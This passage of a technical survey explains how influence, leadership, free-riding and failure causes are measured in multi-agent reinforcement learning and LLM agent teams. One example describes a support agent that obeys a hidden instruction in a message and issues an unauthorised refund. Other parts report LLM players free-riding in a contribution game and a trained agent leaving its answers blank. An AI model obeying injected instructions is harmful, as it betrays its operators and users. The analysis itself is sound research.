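The estimated arrows, averaged over ten seeds, matched these rules. Agent 1 strongly influenced everyone, agent 2 strongly influenced itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly influenced itself. The weak arrows from agent 3 need not be errors, since agent 3 could still block agent 1 or reach a coin first. Pieroth and colleagues had no exact answer to compare with in this game, so the test is better evidence for which arrows are strong or weak than for their exact weights.

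Pieroth and colleagues also compared two arrangements of the board. In one, agent 1 stood next to one of agent 2's coins, and agent 2 stood next to one of agent 3's. In the other, each agent stood next to its own coin. The estimated influence of agent 1 on agent 2, and of agent 2 on agent 3, was much lower in the second arrangement, where no penalty was imminent. These estimates for single states varied more than the overall averages, and Pieroth and colleagues advise comparing the two arrangements rather than interpreting each estimate on its own.

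### A robot that could block the door

An arrow based on best and worst actions shows what an agent could do to a teammate, while one based on social influence shows what its actions did, compared with its usual behaviour. Suppose robot A waits beside a doorway, and robot B earns a reward of 1 for carrying a crate through it. B goes through if A stands aside, but turns back and loses the delivery if A steps into the doorway.

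| What A does | Social influence, in nats | Best minus worst action | B's loss if A did its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stands aside | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks half the time | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always blocks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If A always stands aside, a graph of social influence has no arrow from A to B, while a graph of total impact has a strong one. The strong arrow would mislead someone describing how the team coordinates, because A has never interfered. It would be more useful than no arrow to someone planning for a fault in A's steering, which could put A in B's way.

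The last column distinguishes a robot that could start harming B from one that could stop, which the total impact can't do because it is 1 in every row. The column measures *power*, which *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines as how much one agent would lose if another agent, for one step, took the action worst for the first agent instead of following its own policy. Subtracting the current value from the best possible one would show how much A could help.

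*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) points out that power and scores such as COMA's advantage both compare an action with the agent's average behaviour. The scores use the action the agent took, while power uses the worst one available. An observer who has estimated the value to B of each of A's actions can therefore draw both kinds of graph with little extra work.

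Power that nobody uses can still affect how a team should behave. In Li and Dennis's *Attack-Defense game*, two players each choose X, Y or Z. They get 3 each if both choose X, but if one of them switches to Z, both get nothing. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other does. Choosing X gives the other player a power of 3 over them, and choosing Y gives it none. Li and Dennis train agents on their reward minus $\lambda$ times the other's power. X is then worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and Y is worth 2, so agents prefer Y once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3. A graph of what these agents did to each other would be empty, and it would not show that they chose Y because of the threat of harm.

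Agents can also cause harm without having power by this definition. If every action open to one agent lowers another agent's reward by 10, the actions don't differ in their effect, so the first agent's power and total impact are both zero. To detect this harm, the observer has to remove the agent altogether, as in the calculation of Shapley values.

The two measures can disagree when agents act at the same moment. In the earlier two-man saw example, each robot pushes or pulls at random, and the saw moves only if their choices differ. Pieroth and colleagues pick one robot's best and worst actions separately for each choice the other might make, so the full value of moving the saw counts as impact. Li and Dennis average over the other robot's choices before looking for the worst action, so pushing and pulling do equally well and the power is zero. Impact measures how much a robot's choice mattered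 to the result. Power is the better measure of whether a robot could stop the saw on purpose, because the robot doesn't know what the other is about to do.

### When two agents hide each other's influence

If two robots block the doorway, moving either one aside would still leave the other in the way, so B's prospects don't depend on either robot's action alone. A graph built by changing one agent's action at a time therefore has no arrow from either robot to B, even though together they have stopped B. Difference rewards had the same problem with the redundant robots in the crate example.

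George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, deal with this by scoring groups. They model pedestrians and robots on a grid, where each can stay put or move one to four steps in any of four directions, which makes 17 possible moves. Some of these moves are not feasible because they would cause a collision. The influence of a group $G$ on agent $j$ is the share of feasible moves that the group's actions took away:

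$$\text{FeAR}_{G,j} = \frac{n_j(\text{group at baseline}) - n_j(\text{as it happened})}{n_j(\text{group at baseline})},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of feasible moves that $j$ has. The baseline is the action one would expect of each agent, which is to stay put in all their examples. (They add a tiny constant to the bottom line to avoid dividing by zero.)

An agent can then influence another in several ways:

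- *Solo influence*: returning the agent to its baseline frees some of $j$'s moves.
- *Coupled influence*: returning any one member of a group to its baseline frees nothing, but returning all of them does.
- *Mediated influence*: returning the agent to its baseline frees nothing by itself, but frees extra moves once certain influential agents have also gone back to theirs.

"Mediated" influence here doesn't require any agent to respond to another, unlike the effect that travelled through the clinician. In an example with three agents, agent 1 takes away one of agent 2's moves, and agents 1 and 3 together take away two. Agent 3 blocks only a move that agent 1 also blocks, so its influence appears only when the observer resets agent 1 as well. Agents 1 and 2 have a coupled influence on agent 3 but no solo influence on it.

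Coupled influence is therefore a sign that agents duplicate each other. If it took two agents to block a move, as when each closes one half of a double door, resetting either one would unblock it, so each would have an ordinary solo arrow.

In their detailed scenario, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians and collides with four of them. When influence is scored one agent at a time, the robot restricts only three pedestrians, and two of the four it hits are not among them. The group scores show it restricting all seven. No single agent influences two of the pedestrians, so a pairwise graph would show them as unrestricted, even though the robot and another pedestrian jointly remove some of their moves. Across all eight affected agents, the group scores add 14 influences that are absent from the individual scores.

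George and colleagues then simulated three kinds of traffic at an intersection, with eight agents and 250 cases for each kind:

| Scenario | Starting positions | Behaviour | Influence found only through groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Random | Cross the intersection aggressively | Most |
| Directed | Fixed, to the left | Cross gently to the right, then slow down | Less |
| Random | Same as Directed | Move at random in all directions | Least |

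Influence that appeared only when agents were considered as a group became rarer as those agents got further away, and at larger distances it appeared only in the aggressive traffic. The aggressive agents also started from different places, so their behaviour may not explain the whole difference. Directed and Random had the same starting positions, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to behaviour. A pairwise graph is probably most incomplete where agents crowd together, which is where an observer is likely to want one.

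A single arrow that starts from several agents can show group influence. But with eight agents, 127 groups could act on each one, compared with seven individual agents. George and colleagues' algorithm searches for the smallest groups first and places them in tiers. It sets aside any agent that leaves the affected agent more room than it would by staying put. It puts single agents that restrict the affected agent in the first tier, along with the smallest groups that do so among the remaining agents. It then resets everyone in that tier and looks for influence that they had hidden. Placing agents early can save work, but the search has to try every combination of the unplaced agents before it can stop.

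In the robot scenario, the tiers ranked agents in almost the same order as Shapley values did. Agreement was between 0.93 and 1 for every affected agent, where 1 means the same order. Rankings from individual scores matched the Shapley ranking less well, with agreement as low as 0.22. But the tiers don't give each agent a share of the influence, so George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values afterwards if penalties have to be divided.

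The measure counts every feasible move equally, whether or not the affected agent would choose it. Like the robot on the switch, a robot parked in a doorway scores zero when the baseline is doing nothing, because staying still is the same as the baseline. The simulated agents did not learn or react to each other, and George and colleagues say that this and the simple grid limit how far the results apply to real traffic.

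### Where to put the threshold

Almost every estimated score is slightly above zero, so without a threshold the graph has an arrow between nearly every pair. Han, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how much can depend on it. Their arrows run from an agent to parts of the environment, such as an enemy's health or the agent's own position. An action $a_i$ influences part $k$ if

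$$I(\Delta s^k;\, a_i \mid a_{-i}) > \delta,$$

where $\Delta s^k$ is the change in that part, $I$ is mutual information, and $\delta$ is the threshold. All the parts that an agent's actions influence make up its *influence scope*. With $\delta = 0$, every action influences everything, and with a very large $\delta$, nothing influences anything.

Han and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 0.6 in a StarCraft battle with three agents. Values between 0.15 and 0.45 gave the right scopes, and they used 0.3 for all eight of their tasks. The wide range is reassuring, but they could recognize the right scopes because they knew the game, where shooting at an enemy obviously affects its health. Someone observing an unfamiliar team couldn't check the threshold this way.

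A fixed threshold is also stricter for agents with more actions to choose from. Han and colleagues test each action separately, recording only whether the agent took it. If an agent has nine equally likely actions, knowing whether it took a particular one gives at most 0.50 bits of information. With fourteen actions, the limit is 0.37 bits. With twenty it is 0.29, so a threshold of 0.3 bits would delete every arrow, even if each action completely determined its result.

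Several agents may be shooting at the same enemy, so holding teammates' actions fixed made the real influences stand out more clearly in the scopes. In one battle, actions took time to have an effect, so Han and colleagues had to count changes over two steps instead of one. They collected the data from random actions before training began, so the scopes show what the agents can affect, not what the trained team does. An empty scope marks an agent with no detectable effect on anything, provided the threshold is not too high.

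The observer can use the earlier check with agents in separate copies of the game to set a threshold, deleting any arrow no stronger than the false ones found there. The observer can then vary the threshold and mark the arrows that appear or disappear.

### Arrows that come and go

A graph also goes out of date as agents learn. Pieroth and colleagues prove that their measure changes continuously with the policies, so a small enough change in behaviour can't make the measured influence jump. But their proof doesn't limit how fast the influence can change, so an observer who draws the graph during training should recalculate it from time to time.

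Even with fixed policies, influence depends on the situation. Separate objects in an environment often interact only occasionally, so *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) measures an agent's influence in each situation instead of on average. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) does something similar for teams. Its graph has a dot for each agent in each state, and an arrow from one agent to another if the first can affect the second's next state. A fixed graph is the special case in which the arrows are the same in every state.

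Averaging over states can make influence seem to pass along a chain when it didn't, and keeping the states separate prevents this mistake. Suppose robot B passes crates to robot C in the morning, and robot A passes crates to robot B in the afternoon. The averaged graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C, which looks like a supply line from A to C. But nothing A did that day reached C, because B had stopped passing crates to C before A began passing them to B.

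Le and Ta follow the arrows in order of time to find the *meeting time*, the number of steps before one agent's action can first affect another agent. In their example, one agent can't see or directly affect another, but can affect it in two steps through a third. If no path exists, the meeting time is infinite. During training, they give an agent's action no credit for rewards that a teammate received before the action could have affected that teammate. In the warehouse, the meeting time from A to C that day is infinite, even though the averaged graph puts them two arrows apart. Drawing separate graphs for the morning and afternoon would also have avoided the mistake.

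## Can influence scores show who leads, who follows and who free-rides?

A person looking at an influence graph will probably call the agent with the thickest outgoing arrows the leader and the agent with no arrows a free-rider. Such labels are useful only if a test could prove them wrong, so each needs a definition:

- A *leader* changes its teammates' actions more than they change its own, and their responses to it affect the team's result.
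- A *follower* changes its actions in response to its teammates' actions.
- A *free-rider* contributes little, could have contributed more, and still receives its share of the reward.

An agent can lead one teammate and follow another, or lead only in some situations. Each role tends to produce a certain pattern of scores, but so do other things:

| Role | Pattern of scores | Other causes of the pattern | Tests that help separate them |
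|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | High influence on teammates, low influence from them | It blocks their way; it moves first; it sees things sooner | Remove it; swap the order of moves; set its actions at random |
| Follower | High influence from teammates, low influence on them | It reacts late to something they all see; it keeps having to dodge them | Set a teammate's actions at random; give the agent a clear path |
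| Free-rider | Low contribution to the result, full share of the reward | It is a reserve; it duplicates a teammate's work; the task has nothing left to do; it can't do the work | Remove several teammates together; make the task harder; compare its policy with the best one open to it |

### Leading, blocking and going first

A robot that parks in a doorway and ignores its teammates has influence scores like a leader's, because they all have to go around it and have no effect on it. If the team does better when the observer removes the robot, it was probably in the way. But a team also does better without a leader who sends everyone to the wrong place, so the observer also has to check whether teammates were avoiding the robot or following its directions.

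The order of moves can also create a leader, because only an agent that chooses first can influence others within the same step. An observer can compare two agents fairly by measuring each one's effect on the other's next action.

An agent's habits can also distort the ranking. In the earlier copying example, A goes left 99% of the time, and B goes left 90% of the time after A goes left and 10% after A goes right. A's average score is only 0.017 nats. Another agent that picks sides at random and moves its own follower's chance of going left from 40% to 60% scores 0.020 nats. It ranks above A, although A's action changes B's chance of going left by four times as much. If we set both agents' actions by coin flip and compare the changes in their followers' chances, A ranks first, with 80 percentage points against 20.

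To test whether the teammates' responses affect the result, the observer can show them the supposed leader's moves from a different run. If the team does just as well, the responses probably didn't matter. If it does worse, the teammates were using what they saw, though possibly only to avoid a collision.

### Detecting "lazy" agents

Researchers usually call a learning agent that leaves the work to its teammates *lazy*. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Lazy Agents*, give the word a causal definition. They divide the state into an internal part, which describes the agents themselves, and an external part, such as the enemies in a battle. An agent is fully lazy if its actions have no effect on the external part. To measure the effect, they train a network to predict the next external state, and compare its prediction for the agent's real action $a_j$ with the average prediction for the agent's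 other available actions:

$$\text{effect} = \text{MSE}\Big(\hat s^{e}(a_j),\ \frac{1}{|A_j| - 1}\sum_{a' \neq a_j} \hat s^{e}(a')\Big).$$

Here $\hat s^{e}(a)$ is the predicted external state after action $a$, $|A_j|$ is the number of available actions, and MSE is the mean squared error. They make a similar calculation for the team's joint action and reward agents for both kinds of effect during training.

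This formula doesn't identify free-riders. Suppose a soldier can shoot an enemy, taking 10 points off its health, or hold fire. Either way, the real outcome differs from the alternative by 10 points, so holding fire scores the same as shooting. If the soldier has nine actions, only one of which is shooting, the difference is 10 points for shooting and 1.25 for holding fire. The score is exactly zero only when the soldier's choice makes no difference, for instance because every enemy is out of range. So a fully lazy agent may have had no opportunity to contribute, in which case it wasn't free-riding. The measure makes more sense as a training reward, since it draws agents to places where their actions matter.

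Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved the best results at the time on versions of StarCraft and a football game with rare rewards. In a later comparison on StarCraft, *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) found it the strongest of the methods that didn't use a language model, but noted that it needs people to specify the relevant parts of the state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that states don't always divide neatly into internal and external, and that an agent can be lazy in other ways.

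Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, try to withhold credit from agents that had no part in earning a reward. In their *independent causal learning*, each agent receives the team's full reward if it helped to cause that reward, and zero if it didn't. They hand-wrote the rules for deciding which agents helped. In a game where at least two of four predators must reach a prey together, a predator gets credit for a capture only if it could see a prey just beforehand. In StarCraft, a soldier gets credit for damage to the enemy only if it could see an enemy at the time.

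The method helped most in a game about felling trees, where some trees need several agents at once. Ordinary independent learners did badly there, while agents that used the rules eventually matched a method that trains the whole team together. Pina and colleagues then trained a network to infer the causal links from recordings of successful games, using the handwritten rules as the ground truth:

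| Game | Network agrees with the rule | Network gives credit, rule doesn't | Rule gives credit, network doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Felling trees | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft, three soldiers | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft, five soldiers | 87% | 12% | 1% |

The rules are a poor ground truth for free-riding because they mostly test what an agent could see instead of what it did. A predator that watches two others make a capture gets full credit. Pina and colleagues rely on Granger causality, which measures prediction, and what the watching predator sees does help predict the reward.

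The agreement in the first two games is also less impressive than it looks. The predator rule denied credit in at least 29% of cases, so a network that always gave credit could have agreed with it up to 71% of the time. Pina and colleagues point out that giving too much credit does little harm in training, because the agent then learns from the team's reward as usual. But for an observer looking for free-riders, these are the serious errors, because each one may hide an idle agent.

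Their counts of what agents did are better evidence. In a five-soldier battle with fewer rewards, only two of the ordinary learners fired at the enemy, and the other three roamed. When the network was used to assign credit, all five learned to shoot. Even a count of shots can mislead, because a soldier that draws enemy fire may help without shooting.

### When agents expect different results

A team can also fail when nobody is idle, because the agents' actions don't fit together. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for situations where this is likely. Their method, DisQ, works on agents that each estimate the return they can expect from every action. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return, so DisQ adds up their disagreements:

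$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big| \max_{a} Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_{a} Q_j(o_j, a) \Big|,$$

where $Q_i(o_i, a)$ is agent $i$'s estimate for action $a$, given what it observes. If $D(s)$ at the start of a game exceeds a threshold, DisQ selects that game for testing. Gross and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about one starting position in ten would exceed it.

They tested DisQ in four games, with agents that shared one network and with agents that each had their own. Each test had a budget of 1,000 games, and they repeated it 25 times. A game counted as a failure if its reward was at or below the level that marked the worst 5% of games from random starting positions. Ties pushed the failure rate for random positions slightly above 5% in some cases. These are some of the results:

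| Game | Networks | Failures from random starts | Failures from starts that DisQ selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent speaks, the other moves to a landmark | Separate | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Two agents cover two landmarks | Separate | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Three agents cover three landmarks | Shared | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| A knight and a wizard fight zombies | Separate | 5.9% | 5.9% |

DisQ found more failures in most of the set-ups. It also worked alongside a genetic search, which creates difficult starting positions from earlier ones. In the speaking game with separate networks, 10.8% of games failed with the search alone, compared with 22.7% when DisQ also selected the positions. In the zombie game, the starting positions had little effect on the result, and most failures never involved a large disagreement.

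A low reward could come from one agent acting badly as well as from poor coordination, so Gross and colleagues compared their failures with events they could observe directly. When two agents with separate networks had to cover landmarks, they collided in 47.6% of failed games and 21.7% of the others. In the speaking game with separate networks, the moving agent ended up nearest the wrong landmark in 99.2% of failures, but also in 64.4% of games that didn't count as failures. Low rewards are related to poor coordination, but they don't distinguish it from other causes.

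A bigger limitation for assigning roles is that disagreement is symmetric, so it can't show which agent was wrong. The agents may disagree simply because one sees more than the other. They can also agree and both be wrong. In one failed game that Gross and colleagues inspected, both agents expected a return of about −40, and the game ended at −83. Their estimates differed by 4.5, which was enough to trigger the test and give a warning, but much too small to explain the failure.

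### Reserve or free-rider?

Go back to the warehouse where B delivers the only crate, C would step in if B didn't, and D does nothing whatever happens. Suppose that D is perfectly able to carry crates, and add a robot E with a flat battery. Removing C, D or E from the full team changes nothing, so all three look equally useless. Suppose also that each working robot can deliver one crate per shift. Three further tests distinguish them:

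| Test | C, the reserve | D, able but idle | E, flat battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates delivered if the other robots are all absent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crates it delivers when the full team has three to move | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra crates the team would deliver if it did its best, with three to move | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the other robots together, or giving the team more crates, shows that C is a reserve. Neither test distinguishes D from E. For that, the observer has to compare what each robot does with the best it could do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define this gain as

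$$\Delta_i = \max_{\pi_i'} J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $J$ is the team's expected return, $\pi_i$ is the agent's present policy, $\pi_i'$ is any policy it could have instead, and $\pi_{-i}$ are its teammates' present policies. With only one crate, D's gain is zero too, because B already delivers it. D is free-riding only when there is work left that it could do.

An observer can estimate the gain for a learned agent by freezing its teammates' policies and training a replacement with the same observations and abilities. If the replacement raises the team's return, the original agent could have contributed more. If it doesn't, the original might still have been able to contribute more, because the training may have missed a better policy. Giving the replacement extra information would make the comparison unfair, since the original may have stayed idle because it couldn't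 see the crate.

Removing teammates or adding crates can also give misleading results. A reserve that has trained only with a full team may freeze when several teammates vanish, and then look like a free-rider. The same can happen if it has never seen three crates at once. If agents work from each other's messages, removing an agent also changes what the rest read. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that this biases the estimate of an agent's contribution, and that repeating the test doesn't remove the bias.

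An experiment with language models shows why it matters whether any work is left. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players pay into a common pool that has to reach a target. Most models paid in less when more of their partners were copies of Grok 4.20, a generous contributor. With five such partners, three models gave less than their fair share. Two of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, stopped paying once the pool had reached the target, when more money would have achieved nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start, while the pool was still short. The paper describes all this as free-riding on generous partners, but the case is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Luna, a difference that total contributions alone would not show.

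The same paper also compares an action with a better one. Qwen3-235B often paid nothing in the last round. If it had paid 2 units each time, with everyone else's payments unchanged, 92% of the 323 failed mixed-group games that included it would have reached the target. The paper notes that this figure was calculated without replaying the games. It is still fairly convincing, because the other players have no later round in which to react. But it shows a costly choice rather than successful free-riding, because players in this kind of game risk losing the money they held back if the group misses the target.

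Calculating the gain from switching one agent at a time to its best policy can miss free-riding by several agents together. If a crate needs two robots and both stand idle, neither could move it alone, so each has a gain of zero. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore also calculate the gain for groups, $\Delta_S$, by choosing the best policies for all agents in group $S$ together. The two idle robots have a joint gain of one crate, and the Shapley value would assign half of it to each.

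However, Shapley values can unfairly blame an agent that does the best it can with an unhelpful partner. Suppose two robots could together carry a heavy crate worth 10 points, or either could carry a small box worth 1 point alone. The second robot stays idle. If the first waits by the crate, the team earns nothing, and the Shapley value assigns 0.5 of the 10 lost points to the first robot and 9.5 to the second. If the first delivers the small box instead, the team earns 1 point. Neither robot could then improve the result by changing its behaviour alone, so they share the remaining 9 lost points equally. Delivering the box raises the first robot's blame from 0.5 to 4.5, even though it helped the team.

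Triantafyllou and colleagues show that Shapley values, unlike single-agent gains, can go wrong in this way. An observer should therefore report each agent's gain alongside the gains for groups. Triantafyllou and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about the agents' policies should never increase anyone's blame. For a single agent, the observer can follow this rule by reporting its smallest gain across all plausible versions of the policies.

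Before calling an agent a free-rider, the observer should also check whether it contributes in some other way. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) trained agents that could give each other rewards in Cleanup. One agent picked apples and never cleaned the river, so an observer who measured only cleaning would have called it a free-rider, but it rewarded the other agent for cleaning.

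### What the words add

Calling an agent "lazy" or a "free-rider" suggests that it prefers to let others work, but influence scores can't show that preference. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two language-model agents to solve mathematics problems, with one planning and the other carrying out the steps. After training, the second agent often left its answer blank or just summarized the plan, and it had much less influence than the planner. The pair's score on a standard test fell slightly, from 75.0 to 74.4.

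Zhang and colleagues trace much of this to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each attempt by its number of turns. All else being equal, each turn in a successful two-turn attempt counts three times as much as one in a successful six-turn attempt. Attempts with blank replies tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The two agents were also the same network with different instructions, so it makes little sense to call one lazy and the other diligent.

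"Leading" similarly suggests that an agent means others to follow. The purple agent in Cleanup, whose movements showed the others where apples were, was rewarded for influencing them, so there is some reason to call its movements signals. If an agent trained only to collect apples moved the same way, its teammates might respond just as strongly, and it might get the same influence score without ever having been rewarded for influencing them.

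An observer can test part of what these words imply by changing the incentives. *Discovering Agents* infers what an agent is trying to achieve from whether its decision rule would change if its actions had different consequences. In the warehouse, the observer could reward D for its own deliveries instead of the team's total, then retrain it. If D starts carrying crates, its idleness probably depended on how the team shared the reward. If D stays idle, it may have failed to learn the job. Retraining is necessary because a finished policy usually can't respond to a new reward. The test therefore shows what the training encouraged, not whether D was trying to avoid work during the original shift.

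## How is influence measured in teams of language-model agents?

In a team of language-model agents, one model might plan the work, a second might search the web and a third might write code. They influence each other through messages and through shared notes, files and web pages that one agent changes and another reads later.

The influence score of Jaques and colleagues compares the probabilities of a teammate's actions, but an observer of language models rarely has those probabilities. Companies that host models often return only the text. Even with a probability for every word, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways an agent could word the same decision.

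A simple way to measure a message's influence is to count how often the receiving agent makes a given decision with and without it. Suppose agent A tells agent B that a customer deserves a refund. The observer runs B's next step 40 times with the message and 40 times without it. If B approves the refund 28 times with the message and 12 times without, the message raised the chance of approval from about 30% to about 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 points on the difference. This takes only 80 calls to one model. Measuring the effect on the team's result takes far more computation, because all the agents have to finish the task again in every rerun.

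### Changing a message or an agent

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five changes an observer can make at a chosen step before letting the run continue: to resample the agent's action, to specify the action, to replace a tool's output, to edit the history the agent sees, or to switch to a different model for the rest of the run.

Deleting A's message from the history removes more than its content. It also shortens the history, and B may notice a gap and ask what A meant. Replacing the message with a neutral one of the same length avoids this. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) also describes tests that keep the words and change only their apparent source. In one such experiment, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than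 when the same words appeared as their own earlier reasoning. Deleting A's message therefore measures the combined effect of its content and its source.

The message may also have left traces elsewhere. If A's wrong figure is already in a shared file, B can still read it there after the observer deletes the message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% when each attempt started from a correct copy, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier attempts. A study of messages alone would miss this influence. To measure the whole effect of A's message, the observer has to restart the run from a point before A sent it, so that the file can change too.

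Swapping an agent means giving its role and instructions to another model and running the task many times with each. The difference in results shows how much the choice of model matters, but not how much the role contributes. Two equally good planners would give a difference of zero even if the team could do nothing without a planner. If the observer swaps the model halfway through a run, the new model receives the old one's messages, so the test covers only the decisions still to come.

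### How many reruns does it take?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a team that failed once may succeed the next time without any change. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, edit a message or plan at the step they suspect of causing a failure, then rerun the team from there three times. If at least two of the three runs succeed, they count the suspicion as validated. Suppose that each rerun would succeed with probability $p$ without any edit. A useless edit then passes the test with probability

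$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3,$$

which is 3% if $p$ is 0.1, 10% if $p$ is 0.2 and 22% if $p$ is 0.3. The observer therefore needs reruns without an edit as well, to find out what $p$ is.

The number of reruns depends on the size of the effect. If the team succeeds with probability $p_1$ without the edit and $p_2$ with it, an observer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly

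$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

reruns of each version:

| Success without the edit | Success with the edit | Reruns of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | about 12 |
| 30% | 50% | about 90 |
| 30% | 40% | about 350 |

Three reruns can reveal only very large effects. Testing every step of a 50-step run for a 20-point effect would take about 4,500 edited reruns, plus the unedited ones, and two or three harmless steps would probably appear to have an effect by chance. Testing only a few suspicious steps, chosen from the log, is more practical.

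Randomness also makes it harder to tell which step is responsible for an effect. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose it would decide on a refund half the time. If the observer redraws the decision, the failure rate falls from 100% to 50%. But redrawing the harmless order lookup has the same effect, because the agent then makes the later decision afresh. Redrawing the step that issues the refund changes nothing, since the agent has already decided. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference, here the decision. With few reruns, however, a small effect at a later step can go undetected, so that the rule identifies a step that is too early.

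The rule also picks a single step when two mistakes cause a failure together. In one of Shah's artificial test cases, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%. The two effects, 91 and 70 points, add up to 161 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91. Shapley values, with steps as the players, give each step 45.5 points, and Shah's sampling method came close with 44 and 45. Shah checked both methods only on artificial cases.

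### Restoring the same moment

Rerunning from the middle of a run requires a saved copy of everything that matters at that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how easily this goes wrong. They saved 24 states in an environment built for testing agents, where tools sometimes failed at random. They then restored each state and let the same fixed program continue from it, without a language model.

The restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases with a 5% failure rate, and in 20 of the 24 with a 20% failure rate. Yet five copies restored from the same save always agreed with each other. The save had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so all five copies started from the same wrong place. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every restored run matched the original. An observer should therefore compare an unedited restored run with the original,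 since comparing copies with each other can hide the error. Checking only the final score would also have missed the error, because the score was the same in every case.

Different random numbers do little harm to an average over many reruns, as long as they don't bias it toward either version. A missing file or memory is worse, because it could distort every rerun in the same way. An exact replay may be impossible with hosted models. Shah points out that their output varies even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. A model on the observer's own computer did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

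### Which agent caused the failure?

Most of this research deals with failed runs, and the usual task is to identify the agent and step responsible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, a web-searching agent found a table containing the right entries. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*. The error became visible at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six, but the correct attribution is to the agent that compared the rankings at step 16.

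The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025 with 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People wrote the team's instructions in 58 of the runs, and an algorithm assembled the team in the other 126. Experts read the logs and marked the *decisive error*, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Ma and colleagues report that the annotators were unsure about 15–30% of cases and at first disagreed on about 20%, then settled their differences by discussion.

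Early methods gave a language model the log and asked it for the answer. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare these with later methods that first work out which steps used information from which earlier ones. Their own method traces how an error spread and also looks for agents stuck in a loop. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, instead feed the log through a language model and look for unusual patterns in its internal activity. Later steps often look worse than the original mistake because they inherit it, so the method passes some of their suspicion back to the steps they drew on. These are the shares of runs in which each approach found the exact step:

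| Method | 58 hand-crafted runs | 126 algorithm-generated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| One model reads the whole log | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Tracing how errors spread | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Patterns in a model's internal activity (tested on half the runs) | 34.5% | 47.6% |

When a model was asked directly about the algorithm-generated runs, it found the right step less often than guessing did, but it named the right agent in 59.5% of them, against 29.1% for guessing. Deng and colleagues report finding the right step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%. The method of Liao and colleagues found the right step in about 45% overall, but it used an older language model, so these figures don't show which method is better.

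Scores for the same method can also differ widely between papers. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which builds a causal graph from the log, scored 29.3% and 45.6% on the two parts of the benchmark in Liao and colleagues' comparison. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on half of the runs, it scored 14.9% and 25.9%.

### What the labels measure

Even a perfect score would show only that a method agreed with the annotators. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had tried several approaches in turn, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. Five involved poor coordination between agents. In one of these, the coordinating agent told the web-searching agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the web-searching agent clicked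 something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. The label has to name one agent, though both made a mistake.

Both models scored lower when the label was uncertain. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, and GPT-4o matched it in 44% and 24%. Some of the apparent failures of these methods are therefore probably due to the labels.

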